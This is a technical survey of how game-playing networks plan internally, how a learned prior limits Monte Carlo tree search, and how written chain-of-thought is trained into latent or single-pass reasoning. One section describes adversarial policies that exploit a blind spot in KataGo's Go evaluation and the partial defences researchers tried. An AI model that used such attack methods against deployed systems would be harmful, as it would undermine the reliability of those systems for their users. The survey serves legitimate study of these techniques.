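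The plans affect what this network does. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%. They could also make the agent take a different action that they chose in 86.3% of cases by changing the channels for box movements. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening the weights that extend paths let it solve a 40 × 40 puzzle.

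These agents had no search to copy, so planning can develop because it helps to earn reward. Look-ahead in Leela therefore does not prove that the network learned its procedure from the search. The visit counts leave out the lines that the search examined, so the network had to develop its own way of predicting which moves the search would prefer. We also cannot tell from the comparison whether copying a search makes look-ahead more likely, because the games, networks and training methods all differ.

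### Looking ahead without an end in view

The Sokoban plans lead to the marked squares, and the network has to take account of where these are because they vary from puzzle to puzzle, but the aim is always to push boxes onto them. The network could therefore resemble the policy in the room with the key, which traces a route to the exit regardless of the reward there. The negative values found by Taufeeque and colleagues indicate that a route is blocked, which is a fact about how to reach the goal.

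Leela also trained with one aim. The experiment on piece-movement heads comes closest to showing that the network chooses a move as a means to an end, because it gave the right move a lower probability when it could not use the consequences of a later move. But a network could behave this way without representing winning as an end, if it had learned that lines ending in checkmate receive many search visits.

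On forgotten puzzles, Leela forecast an average winning chance of 21.6% for the player before the right move and 75.6% after it. So although the network's activations contained later moves of a winning line, neither its chosen move nor its initial forecast reflected the win. Even an accurate forecast would not show that the policy chooses moves because they lead to a win. To show that, researchers would have to change how the network values the result, leave its look-ahead intact, and see whether it chooses a different move.

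## How does a learned policy limit the search that is meant to correct it?

A search can correct a policy's mistake about a move only if it examines that move, and in PUCT the policy's prior largely determines how soon it does. On Leela's forgotten puzzles, the search usually corrected the mistake quickly. Even the longest practical search can fail to reach a move with a much lower prior, and a search that does reach it may still misjudge it.

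### How long a move can wait

Suppose a position has only two moves. The network gives one of them a prior of 0.999 and the other, which actually wins, a prior of 0.001. The search has found the first move to be worth 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. It has not tried the second, and AlphaZero counts the value of an untried move as 0, as Trudeau and Bowling (2023) explain in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. If PUCT's constant is 1.5, the neglected move's total after N simulations is

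0 + 1.5 × 0.001 × √N

The rival's total is 0.5 plus a bonus that has shrunk almost to nothing. Ignoring that bonus, the neglected move catches up when √N is about 333, or N is about 111,000. Including the bonus raises N to about 113,000. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move.

The number of simulations before a move's first visit depends on its prior and on the value the program assigns to untried moves. The table gives approximate numbers for a case where the rival move is still worth 0.5 and has the rest of the prior.

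| Prior of the neglected move | Untried move counted as 0.5 | Counted as 0.3 | Counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 14 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 350 | 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 19,700 | 113,000 |

If an untried move and its rival start with equal value estimates, making the untried move's prior ten times smaller means the search needs about ten times as many simulations before it first tries that move. If the untried move's estimate starts well below its rival's, the search needs almost a hundred times as many, because the exploration bonus grows only with the square root of N, the number of visits to the parent position.

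Programs differ in the value they assume for an untried move. KataGo, an open-source Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), starts an untried move at the value of the current position, minus a penalty of up to 0.2 that grows with the total prior of the moves already tried. In this example, the starting value is about 0.3.

Counting untried moves as 0 has the opposite effect in a bad position. If the rival move is worth −0.5, an untried move's assumed value is higher, and a move with the same prior of 0.001 gets its first visit after only 7 simulations. The search therefore neglects untried moves most when it has already found a move that seems good.

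One visit may not be enough either. The search will keep returning to the neglected move if the network values the resulting position at 0.9, but if the network wrongly values it at −0.3, the second visit comes only after about 1.1 million simulations.

### How neglect reinforces itself

At 1,600 simulations, with the same constant and values, a move with a prior below about 0.9% gets no visits. Its share of the training target is then zero, so training pushes its probability down further. The next search begins with a smaller prior, and halving the prior can nearly quadruple the number of simulations needed before the move gets its first visit.

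If the program never plays the move, it also collects no results from the positions that follow, so any error in the value network's evaluation of them can persist. The resulting data contain nothing to show that the policy should play the move.

This loop can break without outside help because the network uses the same weights for every position. If a similar move succeeds in another position, the neglected move may become more probable too. This requires the network to learn what the positions have in common, and in Nim it couldn't learn the parity rule that connects them.

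A search can also leave the policy almost unchanged even when it visits every move, because PUCT divides its visits between equally valued moves roughly in proportion to their priors. Informal tests by Wu suggest that this helps the policy stabilize during training, but it also means the search corrects the policy only where it assigns the moves different values.

### Making the search try other moves

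The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the priors. During self-play, KataGo follows AlphaZero in replacing the prior of each move at the current position with

0.75 × P + 0.25 × η

where η is the move's share of a random distribution over the legal moves. If the neglected move happens to receive a share of 0.1, its prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.026. With untried moves counted as 0, the first visit now comes after about 240 simulations.

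Noise makes the program play worse while it is learning. Trudeau and Bowling explain that it disturbs the policy's training target, and that the value network then learns to predict the results of games between these weaker players. The noise also affects only the current position, so it doesn't help the search find a strong move three turns ahead until the game reaches that point.

Wu found another weakness in informal tests. A good move that the noise brings to the search's attention may look bad at its first evaluation, after which the search drops it. KataGo therefore uses *forced playouts*, which guarantee any move it has tried at the current position a minimum number of visits:

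√(2 × P × N)

With a prior of 0.026 and 600 simulations, the minimum is about 6 visits. But most of the moves that noise promotes are bad, and these extra visits would teach the policy to play them. KataGo therefore uses *target pruning*, which subtracts from the training target the visits that PUCT would not have made by itself, but keeps those made because a move turned out well.

In training runs of about two days, KataGo took roughly 1.25 times as long to reach the same strength without either technique. Together, the techniques use a small percentage of the simulations, mostly on poor moves. They can't help a good move that the value network keeps misjudging, because pruning then removes the evidence that the search tried it.

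Gumbel sampling, which picks a few candidates partly at random, guarantees each of them a share of the search. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) gives an example from chemical engineering. The program draws 16 candidate actions and divides 200 simulations among them. Every candidate gets 3 simulations, even one that PUCT would have searched little or not at all. The best 8 then get 6 more each, the best 4 get another 12 each, and the last 2 get another 28 each.

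The search can evaluate an unlikely move only if the move is drawn as a candidate. A move with a prior of 0.001 is drawn first in only one of a thousand searches on average, although it is more likely to be included when the program draws more candidates. The Gumbel version's main protection against the loop is its training target, which does not penalize moves that the search never visited.

A program can also start its training games from different positions. AlphaZero always starts from the beginning of the game. In the version that Trudeau and Bowling describe, it randomizes its moves only during the opening, choosing them in proportion to their visits, so late positions get less exploration. Their method, *Go-Exploit*, starts many games from an archive of positions that came up in earlier games or searches.

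AlphaZero and four versions of Go-Exploit were each trained 30 times. In 9×9 Go, the Go-Exploit versions won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training and 64% to 67% at the end. In the smaller game of Connect Four, they won 59% to 64% at the end. They also forecast results more accurately than AlphaZero, even in games that started from the usual position.

We can't attribute all of Go-Exploit's improvement to better exploration. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many games in each stage of training and had more results to learn from. It also saw fewer different positions from early in the game. And because it still searches with PUCT, it can still rarely try a move with a very low prior, even from a new starting position.

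### When the policy and the value disagree

All these remedies depend on the value network recognising a good move once the search has tried it. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) tested this in noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero quickly learned to play perfectly with search, but its value network made many large errors. In some positions the policy chose a winning move while the value network predicted a loss.

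The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited, as the loop would produce. AlphaZero's loss also doesn't penalise contradictions between the policy and the value. Good results with search can hide both problems, because the program may never need an accurate value for the positions it avoids.

To measure the contradiction, Grupen and colleagues derived a second policy from the value network. It gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the network's value for the resulting position. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the program's policy and this one.

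The measure exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Suppose one of five moves wins, the other four lose, and both networks predict this perfectly. The policy can give the winning move a probability of 1, but the formula gives it only 0.65, so the divergence is 0.43 even though the networks agree. Cases where the policy picks a winning move but the value network predicts a loss are better evidence of a mismatch.

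One remedy sometimes lets the value network choose the moves in training games, so that its mistakes affect which positions the program visits. It also adds rotated, reflected or colour-reversed copies of positions, selecting those whose predicted values differ most from the originals'. In noughts and crosses, this reduced the average squared error on poorly covered positions from 1.44 to 0.64, where the largest possible error is 4.

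Starting games from random positions made the values almost perfect, but the policy and value still disagreed more than they did under the new method. So covering more positions is not enough to make them agree.

### Why the prior also protects the search

In MuZero, which has to learn a model of its environment, removing the prior can make the search useless, even if the prior hides good moves.

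*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards each learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave. The errors grew with the length of the sequence. They were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose, since its training data contained few of them.

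The learned model limits how far planning can improve the policy. A better policy will often take actions that the current one avoids, and the model is least reliable about those actions. In two control tasks, models from early in training made large errors when He and colleagues used them to evaluate the same agent's later policies. A deeper search does not help if, according to the model, the better policy is no better than the current one.

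He et al. then tested planning directly. To separate the model's contribution from the value network's, they evaluated positions by playing random actions inside the model. They ran the search with the learned prior and with a uniform one, which treats all actions as equally likely.

- With the uniform prior, the learned model gave some useful guidance in the pole-balancing task but failed completely in the other two.
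- With the learned prior, enough search improved on the policy in both control tasks, though by much less than the same search did with the real environment.
- In Breakout, planning with the learned model never beat the policy alone.

MuZero's normal search, which also uses the value network, played substantially better than its policy throughout training. So these results show that the learned model accounts for a limited part of the search's benefit, not that the search is useless.

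The group also investigated why the prior helped. In the pole-balancing task, a search guided by the learned prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model predicted rewards along those paths more accurately. A uniform prior led the search into unfamiliar sequences, where the model's errors were larger. The learned prior therefore both biases the search and protects it from model errors by keeping it near what the policy already does, which is also where the training data are.

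AlphaZero has the exact rules, so its search can't reach an impossible position. But its value network is least accurate in rare positions, so weakening the prior could still expose the search to evaluation errors. Exploration during training is safer in this respect, because the program can play the unusual move and use the game's result to correct its evaluation.

### When more search repairs an error

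More search corrects a policy's error when the policy gives the right move a high enough prior for the search to visit it, and the search then finds that the move is good. It can find this through a correct evaluation soon after the move or by reaching the end of the game. The error remains if the search never reaches the move, or if it reaches the move but relies on evaluations that contain the same mistake.

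Zhou and Riis give chess examples of both outcomes. In one position, White can sacrifice the queen and checkmate on the next move. Leela's policy gave the sacrifice a probability of 16% and a knight move 61%. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 nodes and found the mate after 15. In another position, the policy gave a losing pawn move 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%, but the value network put White's chances after the winning move at 90.3%. The search corrected the choice after three nodes.

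In a third position, from a game against Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela missed it after searching more than a million nodes. The policy gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5%, second only to a rook check at 35.9%, and the value network rated the two moves almost equally. A prior of 16.5% is far too high for the search to have given the first move too few visits.

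The problem probably arose later in the mating sequence. Each later move has its own prior, and how soon the search tries it depends on how often the search reaches that position, which may be in only a small fraction of the million simulations. Until the search finds the mate, it has to judge the line by the value network's estimates. Zhou and Riis blame the policy's poor guidance and note that *alpha-beta search*, the method conventional chess engines use, would typically find such a mate almost at once. Alpha-beta search skips a line only when the result can't affect the choice of move, so it doesn't need a learned prior to guide it.

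Go provides the clearest evidence that an error can persist despite an enormous search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo fails to detect that the whole ring is about to be captured.

KataGo lost all 1,048 games when it played without search. It still lost 95.7% of its games with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, over 2,000 times as many, it lost 72%. Search helped, but far less than one would expect if KataGo had merely overlooked one good move.

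An error in how the value network evaluates the ring itself would explain this. If the network rates the stones as safe at every step, the search will not favor a move that saves them until the capture is within its search depth. By then it may be too late to prevent the capture.

Training on the weakness helped only in part. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

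The first used KataGo's official training, in which the developer had started a small share of the practice games from positions containing such rings. The resulting program never lost to the original opponent, but a newly trained opponent using a larger ring beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

In another defence, Tseng's group alternated nine times between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo learned to defeat the opponents it had met, usually with as few as 16 visits, but the final opponent won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The successful attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Humans handle all these variations about equally easily, so KataGo seems to have learned defences against particular shapes instead of the general principle.

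Replacing the network with a transformer did not remove the weakness either, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. When a program plays only against itself, both sides misjudge the same groups as safe, and their games rarely expose the mistake.

More search was a much better defense against one other attack, which tricked KataGo into giving away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it became less effective than the ring attacks as KataGo searched more. The same program can therefore have one error that extra search largely removes and another that persists even with far more search than it used in training.

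## How is written reasoning trained into a model's forward pass?

Trainers move written reasoning into a model's forward pass by using it during training and leaving it out when the model answers. AlphaZero discards the whole search tree at once and keeps little more than the visit counts as training data. With text, a trainer can choose how much of the reasoning the student model sees and when to remove it. Four methods differ in these choices.

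| Method | What goes in during training | What the loss compares | What is left at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden states | The problem, and the internal states of a teacher that reasons in writing | Predicted states with the teacher's, then answers only | A network that predicts the states, and one that answers |
| Deleting steps | The problem, with less and less written working | The remaining working and the answer | A model that answers at once |
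| Answers only | The problem, and answers on which a slow procedure agrees with itself | The answer | A model that answers at once |
| Latent steps | The problem, with wordless steps in place of the working | The remaining text, and in some versions a teacher's states | A few wordless steps, then the answer |

Even a model that answers without written reasoning runs one forward pass for each token of its answer, so when it multiplies two numbers, the later digits it writes can build on earlier ones.

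### Matching a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) used three networks in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*. One of them, the teacher, learns to write its reasoning before it answers. As it writes, each of its layers produces a hidden state, or list of activations, for every token. The method keeps one state per layer, taking the first layer's from the start of the reasoning, the next layer's from a little later, and so on up to the top layer.

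A second network, the emulator, sees only the problem and predicts one of these states at each of its own layers. Its loss is

Σ ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖²

where z_l is the teacher's state at layer *l* and ẑ_l is the prediction. The third network, the student, learns to produce the answer from the teacher's states, and at run time it receives the emulator's predictions instead. Work that the teacher spread over many passes now has to fit into the layers of one.

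Squared error works poorly when a problem has several valid solutions. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. The prediction with the lowest average error lies midway between the teacher's states for the two solutions and matches neither. Deng and colleagues therefore let the emulator choose among alternatives, which raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2% on validation problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems.

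In a final phase, the emulator and the student train together on answers alone. This raised GPT-2 Medium from 9.4% to 21.9% on GSM8K. Before this phase, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but afterwards they could not. The loss in this phase did not reward resemblance to the teacher's reasoning, and the model's reasoning seems to have diverged from it.

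### Deleting the steps one token at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, needed only one network. The model first learns to write out its working in full. The trainer then deletes the first token of the working from every example, trains the model further, deletes the next token, and continues until only the answer remains. At each stage the loss is

−log P(remaining working and answer | problem)

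The working for 12 × 34 is 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The training data reverse all digits so that the units come first, as they do in multiplication on paper. So 48 appears as 8 4, 360 as 0 6 3 and 408 as 8 0 4.

| Stage | Working the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
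| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the model has to produce the 4 of 48 without having written the 8. By stage 3, all of 48 is gone, but the answer still depends on it, so the network has to work out 48's contribution from the problem. The last three deletions remove 360 in the same way. At stage 6, the model writes 408 straight after the problem.

Longer problems need many more stages. The working for multiplying two nine-digit numbers has 246 tokens, so removing eight per pass through the training data takes about 31 passes. Each deletion changes the task abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, after every one. About 2% of the time, they also deleted more tokens than the schedule required, to prepare the model for the next stage. When they left out either precaution, a network learning to multiply seven-digit numbers lost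 all its accuracy and did not recover. Deleting 16 tokens per pass failed too. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random seed, but one succeeded and the other failed.

| Model and task | Trained on answers directly | After deleting all steps | Writing the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 5 × 5 digits | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 × 9 digits | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 13% | 30% | 41% |
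| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38% | 51% | 68% |

These figures are from 2024 and from models that were small even then, but the multiplication result is still striking. The network cannot have memorized the answers, because it trained on 808,000 examples and there are roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs of nine-digit numbers. It was also 11 times as fast as the same model writing out its steps.

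The method worked less well on word problems, where Phi-3 kept almost none of the benefit of reasoning. The written solutions to these problems were also short, with a median of 24 tokens in the test set. The method can still be useful when it fails to remove all the written reasoning. GPT-2 Small failed on 11-digit numbers without any written reasoning, but with some of it left, the model was right more than 70% of the time at four times the speed.

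### Training on answers alone

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu and colleagues (2024) removed the written reasoning all at once. They had a large Llama 2 model run a slow procedure several times on each problem, and kept the problem only if the answers were consistent, either across repeated attempts or after a change to the input that shouldn't affect the answer. They then trained the model to give the agreed answer immediately. Filtering by consistency needs no answer key, but it lets through any mistake the procedure makes every time.

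The method worked for several procedures, such as rephrasing a question before answering it or removing misleading material from a prompt. It did not work for chain of thought on grade-school mathematics, where the distilled model remained far worse than the same model writing out its steps.

### Replacing words with latent steps

A language model normally turns its last hidden state into a word and then reads that word back in. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skips the word and feeds the hidden state back as the next input. During training, these *latent steps* replace written steps in stages. The model then writes much less text, but its reasoning still doesn't fit into a single forward pass, because each latent step needs the result of the one before.

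Coconut supervises a latent step only through the text that follows it. *CODI* (Shen et al., 2025) also trains the student's hidden state just before the answer to match that of a teacher that has written out its reasoning. *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises each latent step separately.

Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *LoRi*, compare the reasoning as a whole. They observed that a teacher's hidden states, collected over all layers and reasoning tokens, vary mostly along a fairly small number of directions. LoRi measures the teacher's states and the student's five latent steps along these directions, and its main loss is

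ω_C ‖C_S − C_T‖² + ω_μ ‖μ_S − μ_T‖²

Here μ is the average state, C records how strongly each pair of directions occurs together, S and T stand for student and teacher, and the two ω are weights. Since this part of the loss compares only these statistics, five latent steps can replace a text of any length. But shuffling the teacher's states would not change the statistics, so it does not train the student to follow the steps in order. One further term matches the states just before the answer, and another trains the student on written solutions.

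| Model | Test | Answering at once | LoRi, five latent steps | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 30.9% | 54.9% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 41.7% | 70.0% | 74.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 39.5% | 79.3% | 76.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | GSM8K-Hard | 7.1% | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | GSM8K-Hard | 10.5% | 21.9% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | GSM8K-Hard | 9.8% | 26.1% | 34.3% |

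On ordinary word problems, LoRi scores close to written reasoning or above it, and it answers five to seven times as fast. In the same comparison, the 8B model scored 61.1% on GSM8K with CODI and 64.1% with SIM-CoT. LoRi falls further behind written reasoning on GSM8K-Hard, which uses larger numbers. But when Solgi and colleagues let the 8B LoRi student write out its reasoning, it scored only 27.2% on that benchmark, barely more than with latent steps. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the student being worse than its teacher at these problems, rather than from the missing text.

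Methods of this kind also look especially good on mathematics because written reasoning helps so much there. Solgi and colleagues found no such benefit to internalize on common-sense questions, where the 1B model scored 74.3% when trained to reason in writing and 90.7% when trained on answers alone.

More latent steps do not necessarily mean more reasoning. LoRi's accuracy rose up to five steps and then levelled off. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (*Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, 2025) studied designs in which a second network passes latent messages to the model that answers. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed roughly flat as they added latent tokens and sometimes fell, and Coconut showed a similar dip. They also tested the systems on Countdown, a game in which a player might have to make 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19). Every system's accuracy fell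 sharply when the puzzles went from three numbers to five, and extra latent tokens helped only slightly. A single model with the same number of extra trainable inputs did nearly as well as the best two-network design, so Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect that the latent messages mostly add computation.

### Why the detour can beat direct training

A network can learn to multiply by first learning to write out steps that it later omits. Training it directly to give the answer often fails, even though its weights can hold the finished skill. To study why, theorists have used parity, the same property that the self-play networks failed to learn in Nim.

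In their version, the input is a list of *n* values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of *k* of them. The network has to learn which *k* matter, and with *n* = 30 and *k* = 16 there are about 145 million possible sets. Finding all but one of the *k* values doesn't help predict the answer, so training doesn't reward partial progress. Kim and Suzuki had proved that direct training with slightly inexact gradients cannot do appreciably better than guessing unless the number of examples or updates grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

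Written steps break the product into pairs. Each of the first steps multiplies two inputs, each of the next multiplies two of those results, and so on. To learn one of the first steps, the network has to pick the right pair out of only 435, and each step has its own correct answer to train on.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a network can keep this advantage as the steps are removed during training. In the first stage all the steps are visible, and the first layer learns to multiply the right pairs of inputs. The trainer then blanks out those products. The first layer already computes them, so the second layer only has to learn which pairs of the first layer's results to multiply. Sixteen values need four layers and four stages. In an experiment with these numbers, the loss jumped after each removal but quickly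 fell back, and the final network was right on all the test inputs without seeing any steps.

The proof addresses an easier problem than an ordinary language model faces. Huang and colleagues used the structure of the steps to fix in advance which positions each layer updates and which earlier positions it can draw on, and they trained only the attention weights. The theorem therefore shows how a staged curriculum can succeed, but the idea that GPT-2 learns multiplication this way remains a conjecture. Other researchers have traced the circuit that one network trained by deletion uses to multiply.

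Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, calculated how much harder it is to learn to skip steps without such preparation. In their one-layer network, the training signal for a result that depends jointly on *r* values shrinks in proportion to m^(−r), where *m* is the number of positions the network can attend to. The number of examples needed grows roughly as m^(2(r−1)). If *m* is 20 and we ignore constants, learning a product of two values takes about 400 examples, and learning a product of four takes 64 million. When the network skips one level of the parity calculation, it has to learn a product of four values instead of two.

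The two analyses are compatible because Li and colleagues describe a network that has to jump over a missing reasoning step, whereas in Huang and colleagues' curriculum an earlier layer has already learned to supply it. A trainer can also supply the step by making the hidden states resemble it. Li and colleagues did this by adding a loss that compares each placeholder token's hidden state with the step it replaces. On a 16-value parity problem, the network needed up to 314,000 training steps to reach full accuracy with plain placeholders and at most 33,400 with supervised ones.

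They then built NatBool-DAG, a set of logic puzzles told as short stories, in which 3 to 10 steps depend on one another. With supervised placeholders, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 95.0%, against 77.9% with plain placeholders and 100% with written reasoning. It was also 54 times as fast as with written reasoning. Unlike Coconut's latent steps, the placeholders are the same for every problem, so the model can process them together with the question.

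Some reasoning steps are easy to skip. A model can learn that the Louvre is in Europe without first working out that it is in Paris and that Paris is in France, because the museum's name alone is enough to predict the continent. Li and colleagues call such problems reducible, and found signs that common-sense questions are more often reducible than mathematical ones. This difference may also explain the mixed results of Yu and colleagues. Their training set contained no intermediate steps, which would matter little for cleaning up a prompt but a great deal for a calculation in which each step uses the last.

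Mixing shorter problems into the training data can be an alternative to training on fully written steps. Deng and colleagues mention earlier work that used this method to train GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without writing out the steps. The shorter problems may have helped in a similar way to written steps, by giving the network something it could learn first.

### Where fixed depth sets a limit

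How much reasoning can be trained into a forward pass depends on the training method as well as the number of layers. In 2023, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, solved 96% of five-digit multiplications after training with hidden-state matching, while the 12-layer GPT-2 Small solved 10%. This looked like direct evidence that the fixed number of layers limits how much reasoning fits into a forward pass, but about six months later GPT-2 Small reached 95% when the trainer deleted the steps gradually. Hidden-state matching had put the reasoning into the states at a single position, whereas gradual deletion lets the network spread it over all the positions of the problem. Extra layers are not enough by themselves, since the 36-layer GPT-2 Large solved 1% after direct training.

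The same 12-layer model reached 14 digits when trained differently, so its failure on 11-digit numbers does not mark the limit of 12 layers. The failure may have come from unstable training or from the 24-hour cap on each run.

A network's depth limits how long a chain of dependent steps it can compute, but that chain can be much shorter than the total number of written steps. In the parity experiment, 15 products fit into four layers because the network computes all the products of one level at the same time. Long multiplication also has many independent parts. A calculation in which every step needs the previous result is harder to compress, although experiments with simple state machines show that some of these calculations have shortcuts. Without a shortcut, a long enough chain will exceed any fixed number of layers. Written and latent steps avoid this limit because each one sends the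 result through all the layers again.

### Robots that skip the reasoning

In most of these experiments, the reasoning is a derivation and no action depends on it. Robot policies are closer to the planner's case. Some take a camera image and an instruction as input, then generate text describing the subtask, the position of the relevant objects and the next movement before they output a motor command. This text can contain an instrumental justification, such as that the arm should move left because the cup is there. Generating it slows the robot down at every step.

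Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, looked for ways to keep the benefit of written reasoning without the delay. One was to first train the policy to write reasoning, then train it on actions. Another was to randomly omit the reasoning from some training examples, so that the policy learned to act with or without it. In both cases the robot skips the reasoning at run time. These policies did better than ones never trained on reasoning and acted much faster than ones that write it out.

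The researchers also varied the training to find out why reasoning helps. Learning to produce the reasoning improved the network's internal representations, and reading it while choosing an action helped the network use them. The first benefit can remain when the text is removed. But a robot that has become better at locating the cup will reach for it more reliably whether or not it still represents the reason for picking it up.

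## Which intermediate steps remain once the written reasoning is gone?

A network that no longer writes out its reasoning may still compute intermediate results, but these may differ from the ones it used to write. Some networks switch to a different calculation, which can work on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones.

### The same answer on every input

Tsilivis and colleagues define internalization strictly. They start with a slow program that calls a network, usually many times, to get its answer. New weights for the same network architecture internalize that program if, on every possible input, they give the same answer in less time. With chain of thought, the slow program is the network writing a series of tokens, and the new weights must produce the last token in one forward pass. Ordinary distillation, by contrast, allows the student to have a different architecture from the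 teacher.

A single wrong answer on any input violates this definition, and training only samples some of the inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore add a looser version, which only requires the fast and slow systems to have about the same average loss on a given distribution of inputs. The two systems can still disagree on many inputs. For example, if both are right 95% of the time, they can have the same average loss but make their mistakes on different inputs.

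Neither version mentions intermediate steps, so a network can satisfy the strict definition without computing any of them.

### A counter that wraps around

Most of the experiments use a counter that starts at 0, adds each input in turn, and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*. With *n* = 5 and the inputs 3, 4, 1 and 2, it goes through these states:

| Input | Sum | New state |
|---|---|---|
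| 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 |

A model that reasons in writing produces the states 3, 2, 3, 0. The trainer then removes them from the left, one per stage, until the model has to give the final 0 directly. The model could also use a shortcut: add all the inputs, get 10, and take the remainder once. If carried out correctly, the shortcut also gives the right answer on every input, so any weakness must come from how well the network learns it.

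Tsilivis and colleagues gave four-layer transformers sequences of 15, 20 or 25 inputs. They also tried a task in which each input rearranges three objects, so the order of the inputs matters. They ran each setting with 30 random seeds and counted a run as successful if the network got more than 95% of the final states right. Networks tended either to learn the task or to do no better than guessing, so the success rate was more informative than the average accuracy. Memorization can't explain the successes on long sequences, because each counter network trained on 6.4 million sequences, and even with *n* = 3 there are about 850 billion possible sequences of 25 inputs.

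Networks succeeded when trained to write every state but failed when trained directly on the answers. Removing the states from the left often produced a network that could answer immediately. In one comparison, with *n* equal to 3, 5 and 7, this happened in about a third of the runs, and removing the states from the right never worked. Tsilivis and colleagues think removal from the right fails because it keeps changing the position where the network has to do the long calculation.

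They then tested the networks on sequences with more large inputs than in training. Networks that wrote their states did almost as well as before, but internalized networks were much less likely to pass. In two runs they tracked through training, accuracy on these sequences fell further as the trainer removed more states.

The size of the totals may be the reason. With *n* = 5, the shift raises the average input from 2 to 3.2, so 25 inputs add up to about 80 instead of 50, which is more than four standard deviations above the usual total. A network that adds everything first then has to find the remainder of a total it has rarely seen in training, while one that writes each state only ever adds two numbers below 5 and has practised all 25 combinations. Tsilivis and colleagues similarly suggest that a shallow network has trouble learning to take remainders reliably over many inputs at once.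 They didn't look for such totals inside the networks, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Width, depth and prime numbers

Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers and about the same number of parameters, so the shallower ones were wider. Width helped more than depth, and the 25-layer networks did poorly. If a network had kept the written procedure, we might have expected 25 layers to suit a sequence of 25 inputs, with each layer computing one state.

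This is only indirect evidence about the procedure, since very deep networks may be harder to train for other reasons. The success of some one-layer networks is stronger evidence, because they have no second layer to pass a state to and so can't have worked through the states in order. Liu and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that shallow shortcuts exist for every machine of this kind. One way to build a shortcut is to combine neighbouring steps in pairs repeatedly, which reduces 25 steps to 13, then 7, 4, 2 and 1, in five rounds instead of 25.

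Depth did improve results on shifted inputs when *n* was 2, but with *n* equal to 3 or 5 even deeper networks remained weak.

Networks had more trouble internalizing prime values of *n*. They succeeded less often with 11 and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16, even though the larger counters have more states. With written reasoning, the value of *n* made no apparent difference.

Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that networks can split an addition into smaller ones when the number of states, *n*, has several factors. For example, a number below 12 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. To add 7 and 10 on a 12-state counter, a network could add their remainders by 3 (1 + 1 = 2) and their remainders by 4 (3 + 2 = 5, which has remainder 1). The only number below 12 with remainders 2 and 1 is 5, the correct state. They prove that a transformer can do this with a width that grows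 with the sum of the prime-power factors of *n*. That sum is 3 + 4 = 7 for a 12-state counter but 11 for an 11-state one.

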